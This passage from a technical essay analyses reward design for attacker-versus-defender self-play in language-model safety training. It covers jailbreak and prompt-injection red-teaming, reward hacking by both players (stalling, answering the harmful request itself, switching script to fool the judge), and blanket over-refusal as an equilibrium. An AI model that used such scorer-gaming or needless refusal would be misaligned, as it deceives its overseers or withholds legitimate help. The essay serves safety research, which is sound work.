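If both players receive a penalty of *c* per turn, their total rewards over *T* turns add up to −2*cT*. This sum depends on the length of the conversation, so the game is no longer zero-sum. To keep it zero-sum, the designer would have to give the defender whatever the attacker loses. A penalty of 0.1 per turn on the attacker would then give the defender a reward of 0.1 for each turn it survives. Penalizing the defender would likewise reward the attacker for prolonging the conversation.

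A per-turn penalty on both sides can also make both of them give up. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and the conversation ends when the defender reveals the code, which transfers 1 point to the attacker. The defender loses 1.1 if it reveals the code in the first turn and 2 if it keeps the code secret for 20 turns, so it does better to surrender immediately. An attacker with a 60% chance of success after 20 turns has an expected reward of −1.4, compared with −0.1 if it leaves after one turn.

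With a penalty of 0.01 per turn, the defender loses 1.01 by surrendering and 0.20 by holding out, while the long attack is worth 0.40 to the attacker. A penalty can therefore discourage pointless turns without changing these choices if its total over the longest possible conversation is small compared with the terminal reward.

### Fixed lengths and early stopping

Another remedy is to fix the number of turns, as La Malfa and colleagues do in their theory. If the judge gives its verdict only after the last turn, the penalty for a breach is the same whenever it happens, even with discounting. The total survival reward also becomes constant, provided the defender receives it for every turn whether or not it has already revealed the code.

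A fixed game length requires the models to continue after the outcome is settled. If the defender reveals the code in turn 3 of 20, the remaining 17 turns use computing power without affecting the result. A short fixed length saves computing power but gives the defender no practice against longer attacks. Players may also learn to exploit a known ending, for example by saving the decisive request for the last turn. Cheng and colleagues varied the limit between three and eight turns when they collected example games from GPT-4, but the instructions included the limit, so the players still knew when the game would end.

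Early stopping avoids the wasted turns by ending the episode when the attack succeeds. AdvGRPO does this when the attack score passes 0.9. But early stopping could encourage stalling if the attacker's reward were the sum of its turn scores. Three replies scoring 0.85 would then total 2.55, while a first reply scoring 0.95 would end the episode with only 0.95, so the attacker would gain by keeping its scores just below the threshold.

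The defender would have a similar incentive under summed rewards. It earns one minus the attack score, so every harmless turn would add 1 to its total and reward the defender for prolonging the episode. AdvGRPO avoids both problems by crediting each turn only with its own score, so a reply that scores 0.95 is always better for the attacker than one that scores 0.85. A single terminal reward would also avoid them.

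### Attacks that pose no threat

An attacker can also fill the conversation with messages that could never cause the failure. If it only asks the parcel assistant about opening hours, the code stays secret and the defender gets the full safety reward without having defended against anything.

A terminal reward gives the attacker little reason to avoid such empty attacks, because an empty attack and a serious attempt that fails both receive 0. Other reward terms can give the empty attack a higher expected reward than a serious one. If the attacker loses 0.1 per turn, an empty one-turn message receives −0.10, while a five-turn attack that works 2% of the time has an expected reward of −0.48. A penalty for drifting from the reference model can have the same effect if that model tends to refuse to write attacks.

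Empty attacks also weaken the defender's training. Suppose genuine attacks succeed half the time against a careless defender and never against a careful one. Carelessness then lowers the defender's average reward by 0.5 per conversation if every attack is genuine, but by only 0.1 if 80% of attacks are empty. In the second case, the careless defender also appears to stop 90% of attacks.

Researchers have observed several attackers that failed to play their role:

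- Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 models sometimes refused while playing the attacker in Self-RedTeam. One responded to a harmless seed prompt by saying that it could not provide something historically inaccurate. The researchers attribute this to Llama's known tendency to refuse too much. Qwen attackers refused less than 0.11% of the time.
- *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that attackers in multi-turn training commonly answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to make the defender answer it. AdvGRPO therefore sets the message score to zero when formatting such as code blocks or numbered lists suggests that the attacker has done this.
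- La Malfa and colleagues report that the untrained DeepSeek attacker often copied its seed prompt word for word. In preliminary runs where DeepSeek also served as the judge, conversations drifted away from the attack's goal, so the researchers used Qwen as the judge instead.

Attackers fail at their role in these cases, but this doesn't show that the reward caused the failures. Two of the cases involve habits or weaknesses the models had before training.

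### The "defanged" verdict

La Malfa and colleagues have their judge give a separate verdict, "defanged", when the attacker never poses a genuine threat. Genuine attacks that the defender refuses get a different verdict, so the designer can penalise the attacker for an empty attack without crediting the defender with a successful defence.

Penalizing empty attacks can also provide a training signal when every attack fails. Suppose a group of ten attempts contains four empty attacks and six genuine failures. If all of them earn 0, GRPO produces no update. If the empty attacks earn −1 instead, they have an advantage of about −1.22 and the genuine failures about +0.82, so the attacker learns to make serious attempts even before one succeeds.

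One drawback of the separate verdict is that the game is no longer zero-sum. In La Malfa and colleagues' reward table, the two agents' rewards for a defanged attempt add up to −1. The judge must also distinguish a feeble attack from a subtle one, which is especially difficult with mosaic attacks, whose individual messages are meant to look harmless. If the defender refuses early and the attack is never completed, the judge may mistake it for an empty one. The penalty would then push the attacker towards openly harmful requests, which are easier to recognise as genuine attacks.

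Empty attacks also make success rates harder to interpret, because a falling rate can mean either a stronger defender or a weaker attacker. Testing each trained player against an untrained opponent, as La Malfa and colleagues did, separates the two.

### Why refusing everything is an equilibrium

La Malfa and colleagues prove that refusing every request is an equilibrium strategy for the defender when the game scores only safety. The defender receives −1 if the conversation ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and the attacker receives the negative. For an attacker strategy α and a defender strategy δ, the defender's expected payoff is

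$$V(\alpha, \delta) = -\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \alpha, \delta) \le 0$$

The proof assumes that a conversation in which the defender refuses every request can't be a failure, so a defender that always refuses has a payoff of 0 against every attacker. Neither side can gain by changing strategy, because the defender can never earn more than 0 and the attacker earns 0 against this defender whatever it does. Always refusing is therefore in equilibrium with any attacker strategy.

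Since this holds for every attacker strategy, a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that sends only empty messages are also in equilibrium. Neither can improve its payoff by changing strategy alone, even though neither does anything useful.

The assumption about refusals suits the parcel assistant, which can't reveal the code if it says nothing of substance, but it would not suit a task such as relaying an emergency call, where doing nothing is a failure.

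If a defender is trained on safety alone, earning −1 when an attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, refusing every request earns 0. A defender that helps honest users and stops every attack earns the same, but blanket refusal is easier to learn. A defender still learning to tell requests apart might stop 90% of attacks and average −0.1 per attack, so training would push it towards refusing more.

### Adding benign tasks

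The usual remedy is to mix benign tasks into training and reward the defender for helping with them. How well this works depends on the proportion of benign tasks. Suppose the defender earns 1 for a helpful answer to a benign request and -1 for a successful attack. A selective defender helps with 95% of benign requests and lets 10% of attacks succeed. A careless defender answers every request and lets 50% of attacks succeed. The table gives their average rewards.

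| Share of benign tasks | Refuses everything | Selective | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.048 | −0.425 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.425 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.845 | 0.850 |

Refusing everything is still the best strategy when there are too few benign tasks. When there are too many, the careless defender slightly outscores the selective one, because the few extra benign requests it answers outweigh its extra breaches. Changing the size of the helpfulness reward has a similar effect. A designer who combines the two objectives also sets how much help offsets one breach.

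AdvGRPO includes benign tasks to prevent blanket refusal. A judge scores the defender's answers to these tasks on how well they address the request and how much detail they give.

On adversarial tasks, AdvGRPO's reward can still favour a refusal over a safe and useful reply. A relevant, detailed but harmless reply can have an attack score of 0.5, which gives the defender a reward of 0.5, while a refusal that the judge marks as unrelated to the goal earns 1. The defender therefore has little incentive to look for the part of a suspicious request that it could safely answer.

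The benign tasks must also resemble the honest requests that the defender might mistake for attacks. AdvGRPO takes its benign tasks directly from a dataset, while its attacker writes the adversarial prompts, so the defender could do well by refusing anything written in the attacker's style. La Malfa and colleagues generated their benign seeds by filling fixed templates with different topics. Their Qwen defender refused almost none of the held-out prompts made this way but refused more of the benign prompts from other sources, which suggests that some of its helpfulness was specific to the templates.

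Paulus and colleagues address this by having the attacker rewrite benign requests too. They instruct it to make each request look prohibited while keeping the original harmless intent, so that the defender is more likely to refuse it. The defender then can't use the attacker's style to identify harmful requests, because harmless ones may have it too. However, the attacker may turn a benign request into a harmful one, and training would then penalize the defender for correctly refusing it. The method therefore needs a reliable check that the rewritten request is still benign, such as Self-RedTeam's revision reward.

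It is unclear how much the rewriting helps. Paulus and colleagues' defender complied with 81.2% of the benign prompts in XSTest, a public test for needless refusals, while AdvGRPO's complied with 95.6%. The methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the benign tasks.

### Safety as a constraint

Instead of giving breaches a price, the designer can rule them out and choose the most helpful of the remaining defenders. La Malfa and colleagues express this as

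$$\max_{\delta \in D_0} \ \inf_{\omega} \ \mathbb{E}\left[B_\omega(\delta)\right]$$

Here *D*₀ is the set of defenders that never fail against any attacker, ω is a type of honest user, and *B*_ω(δ) measures how helpful defender δ is to that user. The objective is to maximize the defender's helpfulness to the type of user it helps least.

A defender that refuses everything belongs to *D*₀ but has zero helpfulness. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender with an accurate running memory is at least as helpful as this one to every honest user, and strictly more helpful to some if their conversations reach a point where it can safely give a useful answer. To prove that the defender with memory is the best possible under the constraint, they need further assumptions. One is that helpfulness adds up turn by turn. Another is that whenever the defender refuses a risky request from an honest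 user, an attacker could have reached the same point and would have succeeded if the defender had answered.

Because the objective considers only the worst case, blanket refusal can still be among the best strategies. Suppose one honest customer's conversation is identical to an attack throughout. A defender that never fails has to refuse that customer's requests, so the lowest helpfulness across users is zero for every defender in *D*₀. A defender that helps all the other customers then scores the same as one that helps nobody. Averaging helpfulness over users would distinguish the two, but the designer would have to decide how much each type of user counts.

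Training also can't confirm that a defender never fails, because it covers only a limited number of conversations. La Malfa and colleagues did not use this constrained objective to train their models. A practical version might allow a small failure rate, such as 1%, and raise the penalty for a breach whenever the measured rate exceeds it. In self-play, that rate depends on the current attacker. If the attacker sends mostly empty messages, the measured rate and the penalty both fall, and the defender may get worse at resisting attacks before the attacker improves.

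## Rewards that mislead one side

In self-play, a reward that misleads one player also changes what the other player trains against. Suppose the judge mistakes a bay number in the parcel assistant's reply for the door code. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for a failure that never happened, and because the game is zero-sum, the defender loses 1 for a harmless answer.

### Judge errors that fall on one player

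Random errors mainly weaken the training signal. Let *s* be the true success rate of an attack, *m* the share of real failures the judge misses, and *f* the share of safe conversations it marks as failures. The measured success rate is

$$s(1-m) + (1-s)f = f + (1-m-f)\,s$$

If *m* and *f* are both 10%, attacks that succeed 20% and 40% of the time have measured success rates of 26% and 42%. The better attack still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16.

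Errors that depend on the type of attack do more damage. Suppose a direct request obtains the code 40% of the time and the judge always scores it correctly. A confusing question about bay numbers never obtains the code, but the judge marks half of the defender's harmless replies as failures. The attacker's average reward is 0.4 for the direct request and 0.5 for the confusing question, so training favours the attack that never works. The defender can avoid the false penalties only by refusing harmless questions about bays, and it gets less and less practice against the direct request.

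The opposite error misleads the defender. If the judge looks only for digits and misses a code written out in words, the defender earns the full reward despite leaking the code. The attacker earns nothing for an attack that worked, so training steers it away from the weakness. Turn-by-turn safety scores have the same effect when they miss harm that builds up over several turns.

In La Malfa and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma runs, the judge is a separate copy of the untrained model the players started from, so it may miss the same kinds of harm as the defender it scores.

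### Guards against exploiting the scorer

Designers add checks for behaviour that would earn a reward without doing the role's task.

| Failure | Guard |
|---|---|
| The attacker answers the harmful request itself | AdvGRPO sets the attacker's message score to zero. GPT-Red's training rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content. |
| The attacker drops the original goal | AdvGRPO's judge marks faithfulness to the goal. In AdvGame, an unfaithful attack can't win a comparison with a faithful one. |
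| The defender switches language to evade the scorer | AdvGRPO sets the defender's reward to zero. |
| The attacker breaks the rules of the exercise | GPT-Red's attacker earns zero. |

An attacker can answer a harmful request itself, then ask the defender only to translate or tidy up the answer. A judge that reads only the defender's reply finds harmful content and credits the attacker, though the defender has added nothing new. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks for this reason.

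AdvGRPO's guard is weaker because it changes only the message score, which has half the weight of the attack score. Suppose a group has two attempts, one that cheats in this way and draws a harmful reply, and one that is honest and fails. After separate normalisation, the cheating attempt has +1 for its attack score and −1 for its message score, so its weighted total is +0.5, while the honest attempt's is −0.5. Training would still favour cheating whenever it produced a reply the judge scored highly.

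An attacker might drop its assigned goal and seek an easier harmful reply that earns the same reward. Paulus and colleagues separately check whether each rewritten prompt is faithful to the original, and they also protect the defender from the effects of unfaithful rewrites. If the attacker turns a benign request into a harmful one, a reward based on the original label would penalise the defender for refusing. When a prompt is unfaithful, AdvGame picks the winner between two replies at random, which adds noise but favours neither reply on average.

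The language check in *Learning to Attack and Defend* applies when the goal is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the reply are non-Latin. Without it, a defender could comply in another script, get a low attack score from a judge that misread the reply, and earn a reward of almost 1. The check reduces that reward to zero, the same as for the worst possible breach. It would miss a reply in French or Indonesian, which use the Latin alphabet, and would penalize an honest translation into Russian.

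GPT-Red's validity rules describe what a real attacker could control. GPT-Red may change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the file that holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. If it replaces an image that the defender needs, the new image must keep the facts needed for the original task. Without such rules, the attacker could win by making the task impossible, and the defender might learn to distrust instructions it should follow.

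Both programs and language models enforce these rules, and Wallace and colleagues judge the checks highly effective based on a qualitative assessment. A wrongly rejected attack receives the same zero reward as a failed one, so if the checks systematically rejected valid attacks of some kind, the attacker would learn to avoid a real weakness. The filter that rejects jailbreaks that don't resemble plausible user conversations carries a similar risk if real attackers use implausible ones.

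These guards can also leave the game unbalanced. The two players' rewards in AdvGRPO normally add up to 1, but if the language check sets the defender's reward to zero while the attacker keeps its low attack score, the total is almost zero.

### Splitting the rewards into two parts

La Malfa and colleagues measure how far their rewards depart from a zero-sum game. Let *J*_A and *J*_D be the total rewards of the attacker and defender in one conversation, and define

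$$U = \frac{J_A - J_D}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{J_A + J_D}{2}$$

Adding and subtracting these gives

$$J_A = U + C, \qquad J_D = -U + C$$

*U* is the zero-sum core, which one player gains at the other's expense. *C* is the common part, which both gain or lose together. For example, if a verdict gives the attacker −1 and the defender 0, *U* and *C* are both −0.5.

In their training, each player receives a reward for the judge's verdict *v*, and the attacker also gains 1.5 times the final progress score Φ while the defender loses the same amount. The progress terms cancel in the sum, so

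$$U = \frac{r_A(v) - r_D(v)}{2} + 1.5\,\Phi, \qquad C = \frac{r_A(v) + r_D(v)}{2}$$

The common part therefore depends only on the verdict. La Malfa and colleagues list it as 0 for a successful attack, 0.10 for partial progress, −0.15 for a refusal by the defender and −0.50 for the "defanged" verdict on empty attacks. They give its full range, Δ, as 0.50, but the listed values span 0.60. A range of 0.50 would be right if the value for partial progress were zero or negative.

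This range limits how much the common part can distort an equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. If the attacker switches from strategy σ to σ′ in the trained game, its gain in the core is

$$U(\sigma') - U(\sigma) = \big[J_A(\sigma') - J_A(\sigma)\big] - \big[C(\sigma') - C(\sigma)\big] \le \varepsilon + \Delta$$

The first bracket is at most ε by definition, and the common part can fall by at most its range, Δ. The same argument works for the defender, so every ε-equilibrium of the trained game is an (ε + Δ)-equilibrium of the core. The bound is ε + 0.5 with the stated range and ε + 0.6 with the listed values.

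Even the smaller figure is loose for rewards of this size. At an exact equilibrium of the trained game, a player might still be able to gain 0.5 in the core, which equals 33 points on the judge's 100-point progress scale. If the core gave only 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, the same gain would raise an attacker's success rate by 50 percentage points.

The real distortion is probably smaller. It would approach either limit only if the attacker improved its position in the core while switching from constant success or partial success to constant empty attacks. A switch from refused attacks to empty ones is more plausible, and it lowers the common part by 0.35. The trained game is designed to discourage that switch.

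The result also doesn't establish whether training reaches an equilibrium. The core still rewards the judge's estimate of progress instead of actual failures.

The bound does not cover benign conversations, where the attacker always receives −1. The effect of this constant penalty depends on the baseline against which rewards are compared. If the baseline is the average for conversations from the same seed prompt, every attacker reward in a benign group equals it and the penalty cancels. Suppose instead that the baseline is the average for a batch in which half the conversations are benign, and the attacker averages 0 in the harmful ones. The baseline is then −0.5, so benign conversations score 0.5 below it and harmful ones average 0.5 above it. Training makes the attacker's messages in benign conversations less likely, even if it played its part perfectly. La Malfa and colleagues describe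 a separate baseline for each seed in their account of training, but a batch baseline for the run in which they measured conflicting updates.

### AdvGame and the case against zero-sum rewards

Paulus and colleagues at Meta introduced AdvGame in December 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Its defender is meant to respond to a harmful request with a deflection, meaning safe information on a related subject. AdvGame abandons the zero-sum reward because that reward lets the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish.

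The following simplified scores show the effect. The defender's reward for a harmful request is its deflection score.

| Reply to a harmful request | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, and gibberish may be much easier to cause. AdvGame rewards the attacker only for making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, so the attacker earns nothing from gibberish. In the table, the AdvGame rewards add up to 1 for the first two replies and 0 for gibberish, so the game would be constant-sum if gibberish were excluded.

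The objection is weaker against rewards with two zero-sum terms, such as those in Self-RedTeam. If each term is either 1 or −1, the attacker gets 2 for a harmful answer and −2 for a refusal. Gibberish counts as harmless but not as a refusal, so the terms cancel and the attacker gets 0. The reward is still higher for gibberish than for a refusal, but it is highest for a harmful answer, so the attacker has an incentive to elicit one.

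AdvGame also replaces scores with comparisons. The attacker writes two versions of each seed prompt, and the defender gives two replies to each version. The judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares the two attacks using those better replies. This favours reliable attacks, because one that draws a bad reply half the time would draw two bad replies only a quarter of the time if the replies are independent.

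Both players learn through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of texts. For a winning reply *y*_w and a losing reply *y*_l to the same prompt *x*, the defender's loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and π_ref is the reference model. The loss falls when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser than it was under the reference model. The setting β controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference model.

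Paulus and colleagues argue that comparisons are harder to exploit than scores, because language models are more reliable at picking the better of two replies than at assigning a number. GRPO already removes an error that shifts every score in a group equally, so comparisons help mainly when the judge scores similar replies inconsistently. Comparisons also discard information about how good each reply is, so one reply still wins even if both reveal the door code.

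### How much the zero-sum choice explains

*Learning to Attack and Defend* compares three methods on the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It takes its figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues. The first four result columns show attack success rates, and the last shows compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest compliance |
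|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |

AdvGame's defender resists far more attacks than Self-RedTeam's but complies with slightly fewer harmless requests. It also keeps more of its general ability. On ARC-C, a science reasoning test, the starting model scored 89.9%, AdvGame's defender 90.0% and Self-RedTeam's 80.0%.

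The comparison can't show that the non-zero-sum reward caused these gains, because AdvGame also gives each player its own model, uses comparisons and trains with a different algorithm. AdvGRPO also has separate models, but its attack scores are constant-sum. It beats Self-RedTeam on all four safety tests without losing compliance on XSTest, so separate models or better training may explain much of AdvGame's advantage too. A direct test would run AdvGame twice and change only the attacker's reward.

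The choice of algorithm is also disputed. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable for this kind of training, but AdvGRPO's GRPO runs were stable.

### MAGIC's sequential game

In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues keep the zero-sum safety reward but object to treating the attacker and defender as symmetric, so they use a separate model for each. They first train the attacker on written examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because a Llama model without this training often refused to rewrite harmful requests. They reward only the attacker for hiding its reasoning, because enforcing the same format on the defender reduced the defender's general ability.

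Their game is sequential, so the defender sees the attacker's prompt before replying. Its solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, the stricter kind mentioned earlier. In this equilibrium, the defender responds optimally to every possible prompt, and the attacker chooses its best prompt against that defender.

The safety guarantee applies the Self-RedTeam argument to each prompt separately. The defender can always earn at least zero by refusing, and an unsafe reply would earn less than zero, so an optimal defender never gives an unsafe reply.

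This proof never uses the attacker's reward, so the guarantee does not depend on the game being zero-sum. AdvGame's equilibrium also has a defender that responds optimally to each prompt separately. However, AdvGame includes the penalty for drifting from the reference model in that optimum, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal defender therefore keeps some probability on any reply the reference model might give. Suppose the reference model leaks the code 10% of the time, a leak scores 1 below a safe reply, and β is 0.5. The optimal defender still leaks about 1.5% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the rate to about 0.0005%.

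In practice, the attacker's reward still matters because it determines which prompts the defender trains on. Wen and colleagues say that finding an exact subgame perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, and their alternating updates only approximate one.

### The worst-case guarantee

The strongest reason to keep the game zero-sum is that the defender's equilibrium strategy then limits its loss against every attacker, not just the one it trained against. The equilibrium attacker already does as much damage against that strategy as any attacker can.

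A reward that only one player receives can remove this protection. In the game from the first section, the attacker chooses request A or B, and the defender can check for only one. Without the option to decline everything, the defender in the zero-sum version checks for each request half the time, and no attacker can succeed more than 50% of the time.

Now suppose the designer gives the attacker an extra 1 for every success with B, to encourage its use, and leaves the defender's reward unchanged. At equilibrium, the defender must make A and B equally attractive to the attacker. It checks for B two-thirds of the time, so A succeeds with probability 2/3 and earns 2/3 on average, while B succeeds with probability 1/3 and also earns 2/3. The attacker uses each request half the time, so the overall success rate is still 50%. But an outside attacker that wants only the code can send A every time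 and succeed 67% of the time, a weakness that the success rate in training would not reveal.

La Malfa and colleagues keep their formal, sequential safety game zero-sum and require protection against every harmful goal an attacker might have. They treat helpfulness as a separate objective, since refusing every request would also provide that protection.

A zero-sum equilibrium protects the defender if training reaches it, but Paulus and colleagues expect that training won't find a good approximation of it if the attacker can win with gibberish.

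### Crossing old and new players

Both players change during training, so the success rate alone can't show which one caused it to rise or fall. A designer can separate their effects by saving earlier versions of both and testing each attacker against each defender. Suppose the success rate falls from 50% to 10% during training. These invented results show two possible explanations.

| Pairing | If the defender improved | If the attacker learned the wrong lesson |
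|---|---|---|
| Old attacker, old defender | 50% | 50% |
| New attacker, old defender | 60% | 10% |
| Old attacker, new defender | 8% | 50% |
| New attacker, new defender | 10% | 10% |

La Malfa and colleagues' crossed test of Qwen, described earlier, resembles the middle column because both players improved. The attacker's gains were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the two test sets but not on WildJailbreak alone, and each pairing had only one run.

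Testing more than two versions of each player can reveal whether the players are cycling through the same strategies. If an attacker forgot older attacks while learning to beat the current defender, it would do worse against some earlier defenders. Wallace and colleagues found little sign of this when they tested saved attackers against saved defenders on an instruction-following task. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

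### Unseen opponents and a second judge

Two players that trained together may share habits that crossed tests can't reveal, so each should also be tested against opponents from outside the training run. AdvGRPO's 14-billion-parameter multi-turn attacker succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1, its training opponent, and on 82% to 88.5% against three models it had not faced in training, so most of what it learned was not specific to GPT-4.1.

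GPT-Red's attacks also worked on models that were not part of its training. Wallace and colleagues replayed them against versions up to GPT-5.2, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

Qwen's defender improved greatly against mosaic attacks but barely improved in La Malfa and colleagues' Crescendo test. Overall results can also hide weaknesses on particular subjects. On AdvBench, the success rate of attacks about drugs and other substances rose from 6% to 18% after training, even though the defender resisted more attacks overall.

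None of these tests can detect a mistake that the judge makes in every pairing. Detecting one requires a second judge that was not used in training. Suppose the training judge finds 300 failures in 1,000 test conversations before training and 50 afterwards, while the second judge finds 320 and 200. The defender has improved by both measures, but much of the apparent gain may come from replies that the training judge misjudges. People would have to read the conversations on which the judges disagree to find out which judge is right.

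AdvGRPO follows this practice by training with GPT-4.1 as the judge and testing with separate classifiers made for each benchmark. Wen and colleagues normally use Qwen3Guard for both training and testing, but also compare its safety judgments with those of GPT-4o.

Human checks remain useful even when the failure rate is close to zero. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on human-written attacks from a public prompt-injection competition, the grader recorded one successful attack. A person inspected the case and found that the grader was wrong.
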